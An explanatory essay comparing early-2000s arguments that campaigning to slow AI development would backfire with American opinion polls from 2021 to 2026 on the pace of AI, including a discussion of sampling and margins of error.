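# Public support for slowing AI development, and the early fear that asking for it would backfire

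## What is being compared, and what a poll can measure

In the early 2000s, a small group of writers already feared that someone would build a machine far more intelligent than its makers and lose control of it. Several of them nonetheless advised against campaigning to stop or slow the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which hoped to build a benevolent AI before anyone built a dangerous one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that a worldwide halt was impossible, and that if the public turned against AI, the most likely cause would be a "technophobic panic reaction", which would increase the chance of unworkable policies. Pessimism about the public lasted a long time in these circles. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI, including that it is "practically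 impossible" to convince AI professors of the danger, "let alone any real fraction of humanity".

In July 2023, seven months after Grace's essay, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters about AI for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for a cautious approach to AI. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up.

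That result is evidence against the opinion Grace reported, at least for American voters. It is less clear how it bears on Yudkowsky's, because he never predicted that Americans would want AI sooner. He predicted what their disapproval would look like and where it would lead, and a panicked public would also have told YouGov that AI development should slow down. So whether the early pessimists were wrong depends on exactly what they feared and what the voters endorsed.

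### Relinquishment, slowing, pause, ban and regulation

The usual word in the 2000s was relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a technology because it is too dangerous. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for it in *Wired* in 2000. Kurzweil answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies Joy feared were coming anyway and that the right response was ethical guidelines and oversight.

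What relinquishment requires depends on the technology. Yudkowsky pointed out that opponents of cloning or genetically modified food can succeed by keeping it rare. He classed AI as a "catalytic" technology, roughly one whose first appearance changes everything after it, so relinquishing AI would require that nobody ever develop it. He called this kind of relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility".

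"Slowing" is a much looser term. Grace counted three things under it: generally slower progress, such as a drop in funding would cause; a shift of effort from riskier work to other work; and a halt to some category of work until people can be confident that it is safe. A voter who picks "slow down" from a pollster's list may mean any of these, or may have no policy in mind and only feel that things are going too fast.

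A pause stops some AI development for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A ban has no end date. As Grace noted, a pause "until it is safe" never ends if the system turns out to be inherently unsafe, so in practice it can amount to a ban. Either can cover more or less of AI development. By 2023 Yudkowsky had come round to calling for a shutdown, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* he wanted it to cover all the large computing clusters where companies refine their most powerful systems, with no exception for governments or armies. He would have preferred to exempt AI trained only for biology, but said he would drop the exemption if it made things more complicated.

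Regulation means binding rules on how people build, sell or use AI, and a rule can regulate AI without slowing it. For example, a company can obey a law against deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and still train its next model on schedule. AIPI's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* covered such a law among other safeguards. *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that every rule imposes some burden and so slows the field a little, but argues that rules on deployment alone (the release and use of finished systems) may slow AI less than rules that also cover its development. AI can also slow down without regulation, for example if investors lose interest.

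Restraint here covers slowing, pausing, banning and relinquishing AI development. Regulation counts only when it holds development back.

### Four questions that sound alike

A pollster can ask whether AI is moving too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2023 question that sorted people into those who found the pace too fast, too slow or fine, and those who were uncertain. An answer to this question is a judgement about the current pace and doesn't commit anyone to doing anything.

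Whether AI development *should* slow down is a further question, and pollsters have worded it very differently. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, collected several of these wordings. Public First offered three answers: accelerate, slow, or continue at around the same pace. Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, unchecked development of AI or government regulation that slows it. In one AIPI question, people read brief arguments before choosing an answer.

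Pollsters can also ask about particular laws. In its *Poll* on European-style rules, AIPI asked voters about the European Union's AI Act and about government limits on how companies may train models. Finally, pollsters can ask how much these issues matter to respondents, for instance whether they would change a vote.

A person can agree with one of these and not the next. Someone may find the pace alarming but not want American companies to slow down, because she expects Chinese companies to carry on. Someone else may want a slowdown but oppose every law that could bring one about, because he trusts no federal agency to write it. The July 2023 poll shows that some voters hold views like his. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development, while 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. At most 56% of voters could have wanted both,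 so at least 72 − 56 = 16% preferred slowing and did not back the agency. That is more than a fifth of the voters who wanted AI slowed.

### How pollsters make a national number

National pollsters question about a thousand people and draw conclusions about everyone. The classic justification is a random sample (also called a probability sample), in which the pollster knows each person's chance of selection and nobody's chance is zero. A cheaper method is an opt-in panel, a group of people who have signed up to take surveys online. YouGov, for example, says a person might join after coming across one of its published articles, and new members must then confirm a second time that they want to take part. Nobody knows what chance a given American had of ending up in such a panel, and Gallup points out that some people, such as those without internet access, have no chance at all.

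Pollsters then weight the answers. If men under thirty make up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each of their answers counts double. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster has thought of and measured. If people who join online panels are more at ease with computers than other adults, and the pollster has not adjusted for that, a poll about AI could be skewed even if its mix of ages, sexes and regions matches the population's.

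Pew Research Center (2023) compared surveys of both kinds with 28 benchmarks from trusted sources such as government statistics. The random-sample panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. An error of six points would not change the conclusion from a 72 to 8 split, but it could reverse a finding that 52% of Americans support a bill and 48% oppose it. No benchmark exists for what Americans think about the speed of AI development, so the error on that question could be smaller or larger than the average.

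### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error with their results. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it "wiggle room", the range in which the true answer probably falls. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* is stricter: a margin of plus or minus 3 points at 95% confidence means that if someone ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should land within 3 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is

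margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *n* is the number of respondents, *p* is the share who gave the answer, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters normally report that value. With 1,001 respondents, 0.25 divided by 1,001 is about 0.00025; the square root of that is 0.0158; and 1.96 times 0.0158 is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. For an answer that 72% of people chose, the same sum gives 2.8.

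AIPI stated a margin of 3.3 points for its poll, which is what a simple random sample of about 880 people would yield. That is a fifth of a point wider than the poll's actual sample size would give, probably to allow for weighting, which makes estimates less precise. Margins for subgroups are much wider. According to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, a subgroup of 200 respondents has a margin of 6.9 points, so comparisons between small groups of voters need caution.

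The formula assumes random selection, and AAPOR's guide limits the margin of error to random samples. Some pollsters who use opt-in panels publish a "credibility interval" instead, which is also written as plus or minus some number of points but depends on assumptions about the sample that are hard to check. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer 2026), a conference talk by the head of a polling firm, quotes AAPOR guidance that a sampling margin on an opt-in poll is "misleading". For an opt-in poll like AIPI's, 3.1 points is best taken as the minimum uncertainty.

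The margin also leaves out errors that arise between the pollster and the respondent, above all from the wording of the question. AAPOR's guide says that nobody can measure errors of this kind precisely. If a pollster asked a million people a question that favoured one answer, the margin of error would shrink to a tenth of a point, but the bias would not change. Election polls give some idea of how much the published margin misses, because they can be checked against the result. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls whose real margin was 6 to 7 points, against the usual published figure of 3. Part of that gap comes from who gets into the sample. No count exists of the Americans who want AI slowed, so the nearest substitute is to compare polls that word the question differently.

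### Salience, issue priority and non-attitudes

If a town council polls residents about leaf blowers and 70% favor limiting the hours of use, the council still doesn't know very much.

It could ask an open question, such as "What bothers you about living here?" If hardly anyone mentions leaf blowers, the issue has low salience, which is how readily it comes to mind without prompting. It could also ask people to rank schools, taxes, crime and leaf blowers. That measures issue priority, which is how an issue ranks against others when a person decides what matters or how to vote. Salience and priority usually go together, but the noise may be salient to a man who complains about it every Saturday morning and still be a low priority when he chooses a mayor based on property tax.

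Another resident moved in last month, has never thought about leaf blowers, and says yes because limits sound reasonable. If asked again in the spring, she may say no. Her yes was a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot by someone with no prior view. It counts as much in the council's 70% as the yes of a neighbour who has been writing to the newspaper about the noise for years.

### What would count for or against each fear

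The simplest early fear is that ordinary people could not be brought to care about such an abstract danger. Polls can test this. Large shares for speeding up, or for "don't know", would support it. So would majorities for slowing that disappeared whenever pollsters changed the wording or offered a middle answer, as happens when people have no settled opinion. Consistent majorities for slowing across pollsters and wordings would count against it. The fear could also be that people would agree politely and then do nothing. Only questions about how much people think about the issue, and how they rank it against others, bear on that.

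Panic is harder to measure. High support for slowing down is not evidence for or against it, because frightened people and cautious people would give the same answer. Polls that ask about several measures are more useful, because a panicked public should support crude restrictions on AI as readily as careful ones. If many people favoured safety tests, for example, but rejected a total ban, that would be indirect evidence against panic.

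Yudkowsky also expected that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". A poll can show that voters want a law, but not that the law would be any good. It therefore can't settle his dispute with Hibbard, who objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the Institute had neglected the role politics must play in making AI safe.

Some of the fears concern people whom pollsters rarely question. Yudkowsky thought that campaigns against AI would make it harder to spread ideas about safety among researchers. Finding out whether researchers did take offence requires surveys of researchers and the record of what happened when people called for a slowdown. Judging public hostility towards the advocates also requires other evidence, because a question about the speed of AI does not measure what voters think of the people who want to slow it.

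Polls of Americans are least useful for assessing Yudkowsky's main argument against relinquishment, that no "we" exists that could carry it out. He allowed that the United States and most other nations might adopt a policy against AI, but argued that as computers got cheaper, other countries, then smaller factions, and eventually a lone programmer would build it anyway. Even unanimous support for a ban among American voters would not weaken that argument.

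Polls since 2023 have surveyed people who could try a chatbot, whereas writers in the 2000s were guessing about a public that knew advanced AI mostly from films. A majority for slowing AI development in 2023 shows that such a majority was possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how the public would have responded to a campaign in 2001.

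## What writers of the 2000s expected of the public

### Joy's proposal and the charge of Luddism

Several early arguments against restraint were replies to one magazine article. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned *Wired* readers that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic course he could see, even though it meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

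Joy seems to have expected to be called a Luddite, as he later was. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the word is now an insult for anyone who opposes new technology. Joy discussed a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, Joy wrote, but saying so did not refute his argument. Joy had no plan for winning over voters and put his hopes in scientists and engineers, who he thought should adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and speak up when others broke it.

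Danaylov's 2010 article for Singularity Weblog, *Bill Joy At TED*, recalled a "huge outcry" in which people called Joy a Luddite. One early reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared within weeks on Extropy.org, a site for people who hoped that technology would free humans from ageing and other limits. It accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on future technologies and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. According to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, Kurzweil opposed giving up whole fields but supported "fine-grained relinquishment", which would ban some dangerous aspects of a technology while allowing general work on it to continue.

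Kurzweil and the Extropy.org essayist were enthusiasts for the technologies Joy wanted to limit. Their replies show how enthusiasts received Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000, but they are poor evidence of what anyone else thought of it. Neither man's case against Joy depended on a forecast of public opinion.

### Panic and bad law

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky answered Joy's call for relinquishment mainly by arguing that nobody could carry it out, but he also predicted that campaigners who turned the public against AI would succeed just enough to do harm.

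Yudkowsky argued that faster computers reduce the insight needed to build an AI, because crude methods such as simulated evolution start to work, but not the insight needed to build a "Friendly" one, his term for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Each year of faster chips therefore adds to the number of people who could build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. If public disapproval slowed AI research but not chips, AI would arrive later and probably in worse hands. A ban would be worse still, because the leading project would then be more likely to belong to a "fringe group, rogue state", or someone else who cared little about safety.

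He also thought that a hostile public would not distinguish one AI project from another, so people trying to build a Friendly AI would be "tarred with the same brush" as everyone else. They would find it harder to explain their ideas to academics and companies, and harder to raise money, since philanthropy depends on public approval more than commercial funding does. These expectations rested on his view that people told of a threat would run in the opposite direction, even if it killed them, when they needed a ten-degree change of course.

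Yudkowsky's prediction about Congress concerned laws that would tell developers how to make an AI safe, which is easy to miss when it is quoted alone. He had heard many proposals for such laws, and every one demanded some "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots cannot disobey. He thought these proposals misunderstood how such a mind would work, because once an AI has stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers have already lost, whatever safeguards they have built in. He expected legislators to choose such rules anyway, because they sound strict and inspectors could check them. Inspectors could not check the better rules, which he compared to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, that is, code built from self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea can be forced only to write something that looks modular.

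That is why he expected Congress to end up with unworkable rules. He expected little more from a review board of distinguished scientists. Such a board could help only if a leading project was less competent than the board, and it would impose its ideas on all the other projects.

Grace later rejected a version of this argument, the worry that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules. She pointed out that speeding up one particular thing requires understanding it, but slowing down a broad area of activity does not, and "ignorant regulations do just fine at that every day". She is surely right that clumsy rules can cause delay, but this answers Yudkowsky only if delay is useful. In 2001 he thought it was harmful, because chips would keep improving in the meantime and he saw no prospect of stopping that. Readers who think a few more years would help safety research, as Grace tentatively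 did, have much less reason to fear a badly written law.

He had little evidence for his forecast that the public would panic, only the proposals he had heard and his impression that technophobia had already "defeated hard numbers" in engineering disputes far less ambiguous than this one. He conceded that an advocacy group would do little of the damage he feared if it raised only realistic dangers and did not describe AIs as if they had human grudges, but he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would exist.

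### Could a public movement bind powerful developers?

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took the opposite view of the public in May 2003. He agreed that the breakthroughs would come from individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, but he did not think they would keep control of their ideas. They would publish them, sell them or develop them as employees, or a government would seize them and forbid publication, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. The dangerous AIs would then run on wealthy organisations' "$5,000,000,000 computers" rather than a researcher's $5,000 machine. Companies would build AIs to pursue profit and governments would build them to pursue power, whatever the researchers wanted.

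He concluded from this that "only a strong public movement driving government regulation" could force these organisations to build AIs that served everyone. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, which he compared to existing rules against companies selling dangerous cars or polluting the environment.

Hibbard also accused the Singularity Institute of contempt for the democratic process, "based on contempt for the general public". The accusation has some merit, but *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is nearly as scornful of academic committees as it is of Congress. Yudkowsky distrusted anyone, with or without a doctorate, who would enforce a theory of safety without understanding it. He did trust the process by which the smartest researchers end up on the most advanced projects. Hibbard thought this naive, and replied that history shows the danger of relying on individuals'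 good intentions.

Neither man had evidence about what Americans would support. Hibbard argued that the public usually protects its interests against the powerful through political movements and would have to do so again, but the need for a movement does not guarantee that one will form. He also was not calling for restraint as defined earlier, because he wanted to control which values developers gave their AIs and did not ask them to slow down.

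Hibbard did report one reaction he had observed. Participants in SL4, a mailing list for people who hoped to bring about superhuman AI, had discussed testimony on the subject before a congressional committee, and he thought their messages showed that individual researchers might resist regulation as interference with their work. This is slight evidence of hostility among people who wanted to build AI, and it concerned regulation in general rather than a proposal to stop.

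### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2006) returned to the subject in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He opened it by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". In the published version (Yudkowsky 2008), he replaced the flat claim that relinquishment was impossible with a classification of strategies by how many people must cooperate.

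A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to do a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to act a certain way, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because one defector or a small group can defeat it.

Yudkowsky thought that strategies needing everyone's cooperation were unworkable, but that those needing only a majority's could sometimes work over decades. Supporters would have to start a movement, build it over years into a recognised force in public policy, and defeat the factions opposing it. He warned against taking too much comfort from history, since historians write about the movements that had an effect and most movements come to nothing. He added that success also takes luck and depends on "the public's prior willingness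 to hear". He advised against such a strategy for anyone unwilling to devote a whole life to it, and said that even one life would not be enough. He thought local strategies, which need neither unanimity nor a majority, were usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but he considered it vastly easier than bringing about a global political change.

He then applied the classification to technology. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, because a single well-funded team can do it. Slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting or relinquishing it altogether tends to require unanimity. If every country but one outlawed advanced AI and kept to the ban, and the remaining country could build it, relinquishment would fail, but the ban could still slow the technology considerably.

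Yudkowsky argued that AI safety would need only a majority, not unanimity, if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and many Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Most researchers would not want to build an unfriendly AI, so a law that required them to report their safety methods, or penalised those whose AIs did damage, might suffice even if some ignored it. But he worried that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that neither condition would hold.

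This objection is about feasibility and doesn't depend on the public laughing at campaigners. His 2001 argument treated relinquishment as impossible, but he now considered a campaign to slow AI development difficult, which left more room for public opinion. Part of the difficulty depended on the public's prior willingness to hear, which can be measured. A poll asking Americans whether AI development should slow down in effect measures that willingness, but not the luck or the decades that a movement would still need.

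### Doubts that anyone would be convinced

In July 2010 James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, challenged the people around the Singularity Institute on a mailing list about existential risk. He noted that some of them were about 75% certain that AI would annihilate humanity. Yet they invited AI's most optimistic promoters to their conferences and gave them standing ovations, he wrote, when on their own view they should have been waging a "desperate politico-military struggle" to stop the research.

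Hughes was pointing out that his opponents' calm did not fit the probabilities they gave, not proposing such a struggle. Sotala and Yampolskiy list him among the critics of relinquishment because he argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. They report that he preferred to regulate AI through the kind of state agency that already deals with other technologies.

Several participants answered Yudkowsky in the discussion that followed on LessWrong, a forum he founded. One, who put the chance of death by AI at 75% or more, called an attempt to prevent AI indefinitely "utter folly". Another reasoned that stamping out careful research could replace a 75% chance of disaster with near certainty of one a few years later. A third thought a global ban might delay AI for longer, perhaps ten years, because researchers would struggle to communicate, recruit and find funding,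 and existing researchers would be easy to track, since they worked in the open. But this participant doubted that governments would find the political will until advanced AI was so close that a ban would be "worse than worthless".

Someone then asked whether enough people would ever be convinced that there was a significant danger. This fear of public indifference differs from Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction of panic, since people who cannot be persuaded of a danger are unlikely to panic about it. One person could hold both views, expecting the public to ignore AI for years and then panic when it had nearly arrived, but nobody in the exchange worked this out.

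### Backlash against builders and backlash against advocates

A year later, in July 2011, another LessWrong post assumed that the public could be convinced, and treated this as the problem. *Self-improving AGI* asked whether people who hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match humans across a wide range of tasks, should keep talking openly about what it might become. Its author thought openness did no harm for the time being, because outsiders took the subject for science fiction. But as robots and lesser AIs became familiar, the author expected people to realise that the claims were serious and try to stop the project.

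The author reasoned that if the public has the final say over whether anyone builds AGI, the builders must inform most of the world's population, win its consent, and wait if it refuses. The author thought that consent was out of reach, citing a figure that about 40% of Americans were full-blown creationists. If the public does not have the final say, the builders only need to manage its opinion, and they gain little by alerting people who will object. The author therefore favoured a "semi-stealthy" international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would pretend to be working on AI of roughly human ability. If anyone leaked the truth, "the public backlash would be absolutely fatal".

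Other participants were unimpressed. One argued that secrecy would make the AI more dangerous, because programmers catch more errors when more of them can read the code, and because a secret team that found an approach to be disastrous would not warn its rivals. The same person added that the post was now a liability, since anyone who read it would have reason to doubt a project's claims to openness. Another took the creationism figure as a sign that people will believe all sorts of things if someone explains how they would benefit, and asked why there should be only one vote. The author complained that the post's score stayed just above zero, so the post should not be taken as LessWrong's view, though it does show that the idea was in circulation.

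Writers in this literature use "backlash" for two different events. The 2011 author feared that the public would turn against the people building AI. Others feared that the public, officials or AI researchers would turn against the people asking for restraint. Campaigners for restraint would have a large audience if the public were ready to turn on the builders, but they would do better to keep quiet if it were likely to turn on them.

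A large majority in the July 2023 poll supported slowing AI development, which counts against the fear that people would not care. The result roughly matches the forecast in *Self-improving AGI* that most people would disapprove of an AGI project once they took it seriously. But *Self-improving AGI* predicted that people would reject AGI outright and perhaps violently, and a preference for slower development is much milder than that.

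This also helps to explain why people who feared AI feared the public too. The Singularity Institute wanted to build a Friendly AI of its own, and public hostility towards AI threatened that careful project along with the rest. For someone who wants all such projects to stop, the same hostility is helpful. Once Yudkowsky had come to support a shutdown, his campaign could use a finding of public hostility that would have alarmed him in 2001. Much of what the early writers meant by a campaign "backfiring" was damage to a project that many of today's advocates of restraint don't want anyone to attempt.

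### The Luddite charge after the 2000s

Sotala and Yampolskiy noted in their survey of the debate that mainstream academic opinion at the time did not consider AGI a serious threat, so they thought regulation was unlikely in the near future. They also expected interest groups to lobby, and thought that a single country's refusal to cooperate might be enough to bring about a catastrophe. Developers who thought the danger exaggerated might follow the letter of the law and ignore its purpose, so in their view advocates would have to convince the people working in the field as well as their governments.

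The public played a small part in Sotala and Yampolskiy's discussion. They mentioned it mainly in connection with an idea they credited to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author, that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", a technical achievement that makes the possibility of AGI evident to the public and policymakers, as the Soviet satellite did for space flight. Full AGI might then follow too soon for anyone to negotiate a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation on balance, because they considered an arms race to build AGI one of the worst possible outcomes.

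Sotala and Yampolskiy were harsher on relinquishment, which they traced back to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had called for "war to the death" against machines. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had argued that societies can and do give up technologies, citing China's abandonment of seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's of firearms in the 1600s and the Western decision to stop using the pesticide DDT. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that Japan and China had returned to these technologies, since Japan fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy, and that DDT has reasonable substitutes while AGI probably has none. They knew of no general-purpose technology that anyone had relinquished for good. As in Yudkowsky's chapter, the argument is about whether relinquishment could work and hardly depends on the reputation of the people proposing it.

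Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expressed the fear for reputations explicitly in a statement that Grace quoted in December 2022. He predicted that a campaign to slow AI research through regulation would fail, because everyone, voters included, "likes scientific research and technological development", which create jobs and cure diseases. He also predicted that it would be "massively counterproductive", because AI researchers would come to see people who worked on safety as their "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

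The first of these is a claim about public opinion, and polls can test it, at least for AI. Someone may like research in general and still want AI research to slow down. The second is about AI researchers, so a poll of voters is not evidence for or against it. Majority support for slowing AI development does not disprove the fear of being called a Luddite, because Byrnes did not expect the insult to come from voters.

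Grace collected some related worries. She attributed to the blogger Scott Alexander the worry that agitating for slower progress would betray friends in the AI companies, whose goodwill helped to make those companies take safety seriously. She also mentioned Yudkowsky's worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading laboratories. Another was that people who love what technology has done for humanity can find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism", whatever anyone else thinks of them.

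She responded to the concern about researchers by saying that many of them already agreed the danger was real. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10%. She argued that people who think that have no reason to treat a call for caution as an attack. Her reasoning is sensible, but it is about how researchers ought to react, and people can privately agree with a warning and still resent a campaign to restrict their work.

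Her evidence about public opinion came mostly from conversations. She could not recall any trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and mentioned a driver in Santiago and a make-up artist who had needed no persuading. She suspected that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the people who worried about AI. Having skimmed some surveys, she thought that Americans showed "substantial though not overwhelming" concern. She said she was not confident about any of this, but her impressions matched the following year's polls better than the opinions she was arguing against.

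Some of the clearest statements of the fear of ridicule date from after the 2000s, although people were already mocking Joy as a Luddite in 2000. When Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment in 2001 and again in his 2008 chapter, he argued that it was impossible and that attempts at it would do harm, not that it was embarrassing. It would be a mistake to read Byrnes's words back into those texts and then present a 2023 poll as refuting a claim about voters that Yudkowsky did not make in them.

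### Five separate fears

These fears differ in whose reaction they predict, so a survey of the public can test only some of them. The table below covers fears that calls for restraint would fail or backfire on the people who made them. It omits the forecast in *Self-improving AGI*, whose author feared that the public would agree with such calls.

| Fear | What it predicts | Who held it | Can an opinion poll test it? |
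|---|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | People will dismiss advocates of restraint as cranks or Luddites | Byrnes, quoted by Grace in 2022, who expected it from AI researchers; Danaylov recalled such an outcry against Joy in 2000 | Only with questions about the advocates themselves |
| Public indifference | Too few people will believe in the danger or want AI slowed | A LessWrong participant in 2010; people whose views Grace reported in 2022 | Yes. Questions about pace show whether people agree, and questions about salience and issue priority show whether they care |
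| Panic leading to bad law | A frightened public will push legislators into crude or unworkable rules | Yudkowsky in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) | In part. A poll can compare support for crude and careful measures, but cannot show whether a law would work |
| Alienated researchers | Campaigns will turn AI researchers against safety ideas and the people who hold them | Yudkowsky in 2001; Byrnes by 2022 | Not a poll of the public. A survey of researchers could |
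| Impossibility of unanimity | Someone, somewhere, will build the technology whatever everyone else decides | Yudkowsky in 2001 and in his 2008 chapter; Sotala and Yampolskiy, in a similar form, in 2015 | No. Even total agreement in one country would leave the others free to continue |

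## Polls on the pace of AI development

### The public before ChatGPT

Pew Research Center first asked its standard question about AI in 2021, two decades after *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned, 18% were more excited and 45% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew later reworded the question, but the answers in December 2022 were almost the same, at 38%, 15% and 46%.

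The question doesn't mention speed, so it can't show how many people would have wanted AI slowed, and Pew began asking it far too late to test the fears of 2001. The December 2022 result comes from the month Grace published her essay, and it fits her impression that concern was substantial though not overwhelming. Pew found few enthusiasts for AI that month, but the largest group had mixed feelings, so campaigners had no concerned majority to appeal to.

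### Questions about speed in 2023

In a Pew survey that ran from 31 July to 6 August 2023, 52% of respondents said they were more concerned than excited about AI, up 14 points from December 2022. The share who felt both equally fell ten points. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so few of the people Pew surveyed that December can have used it much. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the change, but Pew's figures can't separate its effect from those of two other developments in the same months: the release of GPT-4, a more capable model, and a run of public warnings from well-known AI researchers.

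YouGov surveyed voters for AIPI online and in English from 18 to 21 July, finishing ten days before Pew began that survey. Of those voters, 72% preferred slowing AI development, 8% preferred speeding it up, and the remaining 20% took neither side or weren't sure.

AIPI used the poll to introduce itself to the press, and wrote that its core mission was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". An organisation with that mission has a motive to choose questions that produce worried answers. Its announcement also reports the results inconsistently. It gives the share who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in the opening lines and 86% further down, and it describes the 72% once as wanting to slow AI "development and usage" and once as wanting to slow development alone. The wording matters because a parent who objects to chatbots in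 schools might want usage slowed but have no opinion about research.

In the same year, the Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI systems and whether those systems might have feelings, found in its AIMS survey that 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. The 49% is 23 points below AIPI's figure, but AIPI asked people what they would prefer, while the Sentience Institute asked them to judge the current pace. In both surveys, hardly anyone wanted AI to go faster.

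### From late 2025 to autumn 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported "slow, heavily regulated development" of advanced AI. The phrase joins two policies. Someone who wants AI regulated but doesn't mind its speed must accept or reject both, so the result can't measure support for slowness alone. Two months later Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This result also measures more than views about speed.

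Pollsters asked plainer questions in 2026. Pew put one to 5,119 adults on a random-sample panel between 17 and 23 February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. Pew did not publish these results until June, so they reflect opinion four months before publication.

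YouGov asked about the pace of AI development twice in May for *The Economist*. The first poll, of 9–11 May, had the year's highest share saying AI was moving too fast, at 71% according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the second, which ended on 1 June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, 22% said the pace was about right and 1% said it was too slow. YouGov describes the earlier question only as "similar" to the later one. The six-point fall could come from the wording or from chance, so it is poor evidence that people were becoming less concerned.

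From 16 to 18 September 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about both slowing and stopping AI. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few thought AI should stop completely, and the prevailing view was that it should slow down. This is evidence against the idea that most Americans want AI gone. The poll is a weaker test of the forecast in *Self-improving AGI* that the public would reject AGI, since a person could want to keep chatbots and still oppose a machine that matches humans at everything.

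The most recent of these polls, by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, also through a random-sample panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and "a quarter" at about the right pace. The Associated Press's own story, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), gives 27% for the last figure. With 27%, the three figures add up to 99%, so almost nobody was recorded as unsure.

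The table sets out the questions that asked about speed and nothing else. All figures are percentages.

| Dates | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Too fast, or slow down | About right, or fine | Too slow, or speed up | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | AIPI, YouGov | 1,001 voters, opt-in panel | 72 | (in the last column) | 8 | 20 |
| 2023 | Sentience Institute (AIMS) | US adults | 49 | 30 | 2.5 | 19, uncertain |
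| 17–23 February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | 5,119 adults, random-sample panel | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16, not sure |
| 9–11 May 2026 | *The Economist*, YouGov | US adults, opt-in panel | 71 | (in the last column) | 2 | 27 |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | *The Economist*, YouGov | US adults, opt-in panel | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow, for AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, random-sample panel | 64 | 27 | 8 | 1 |

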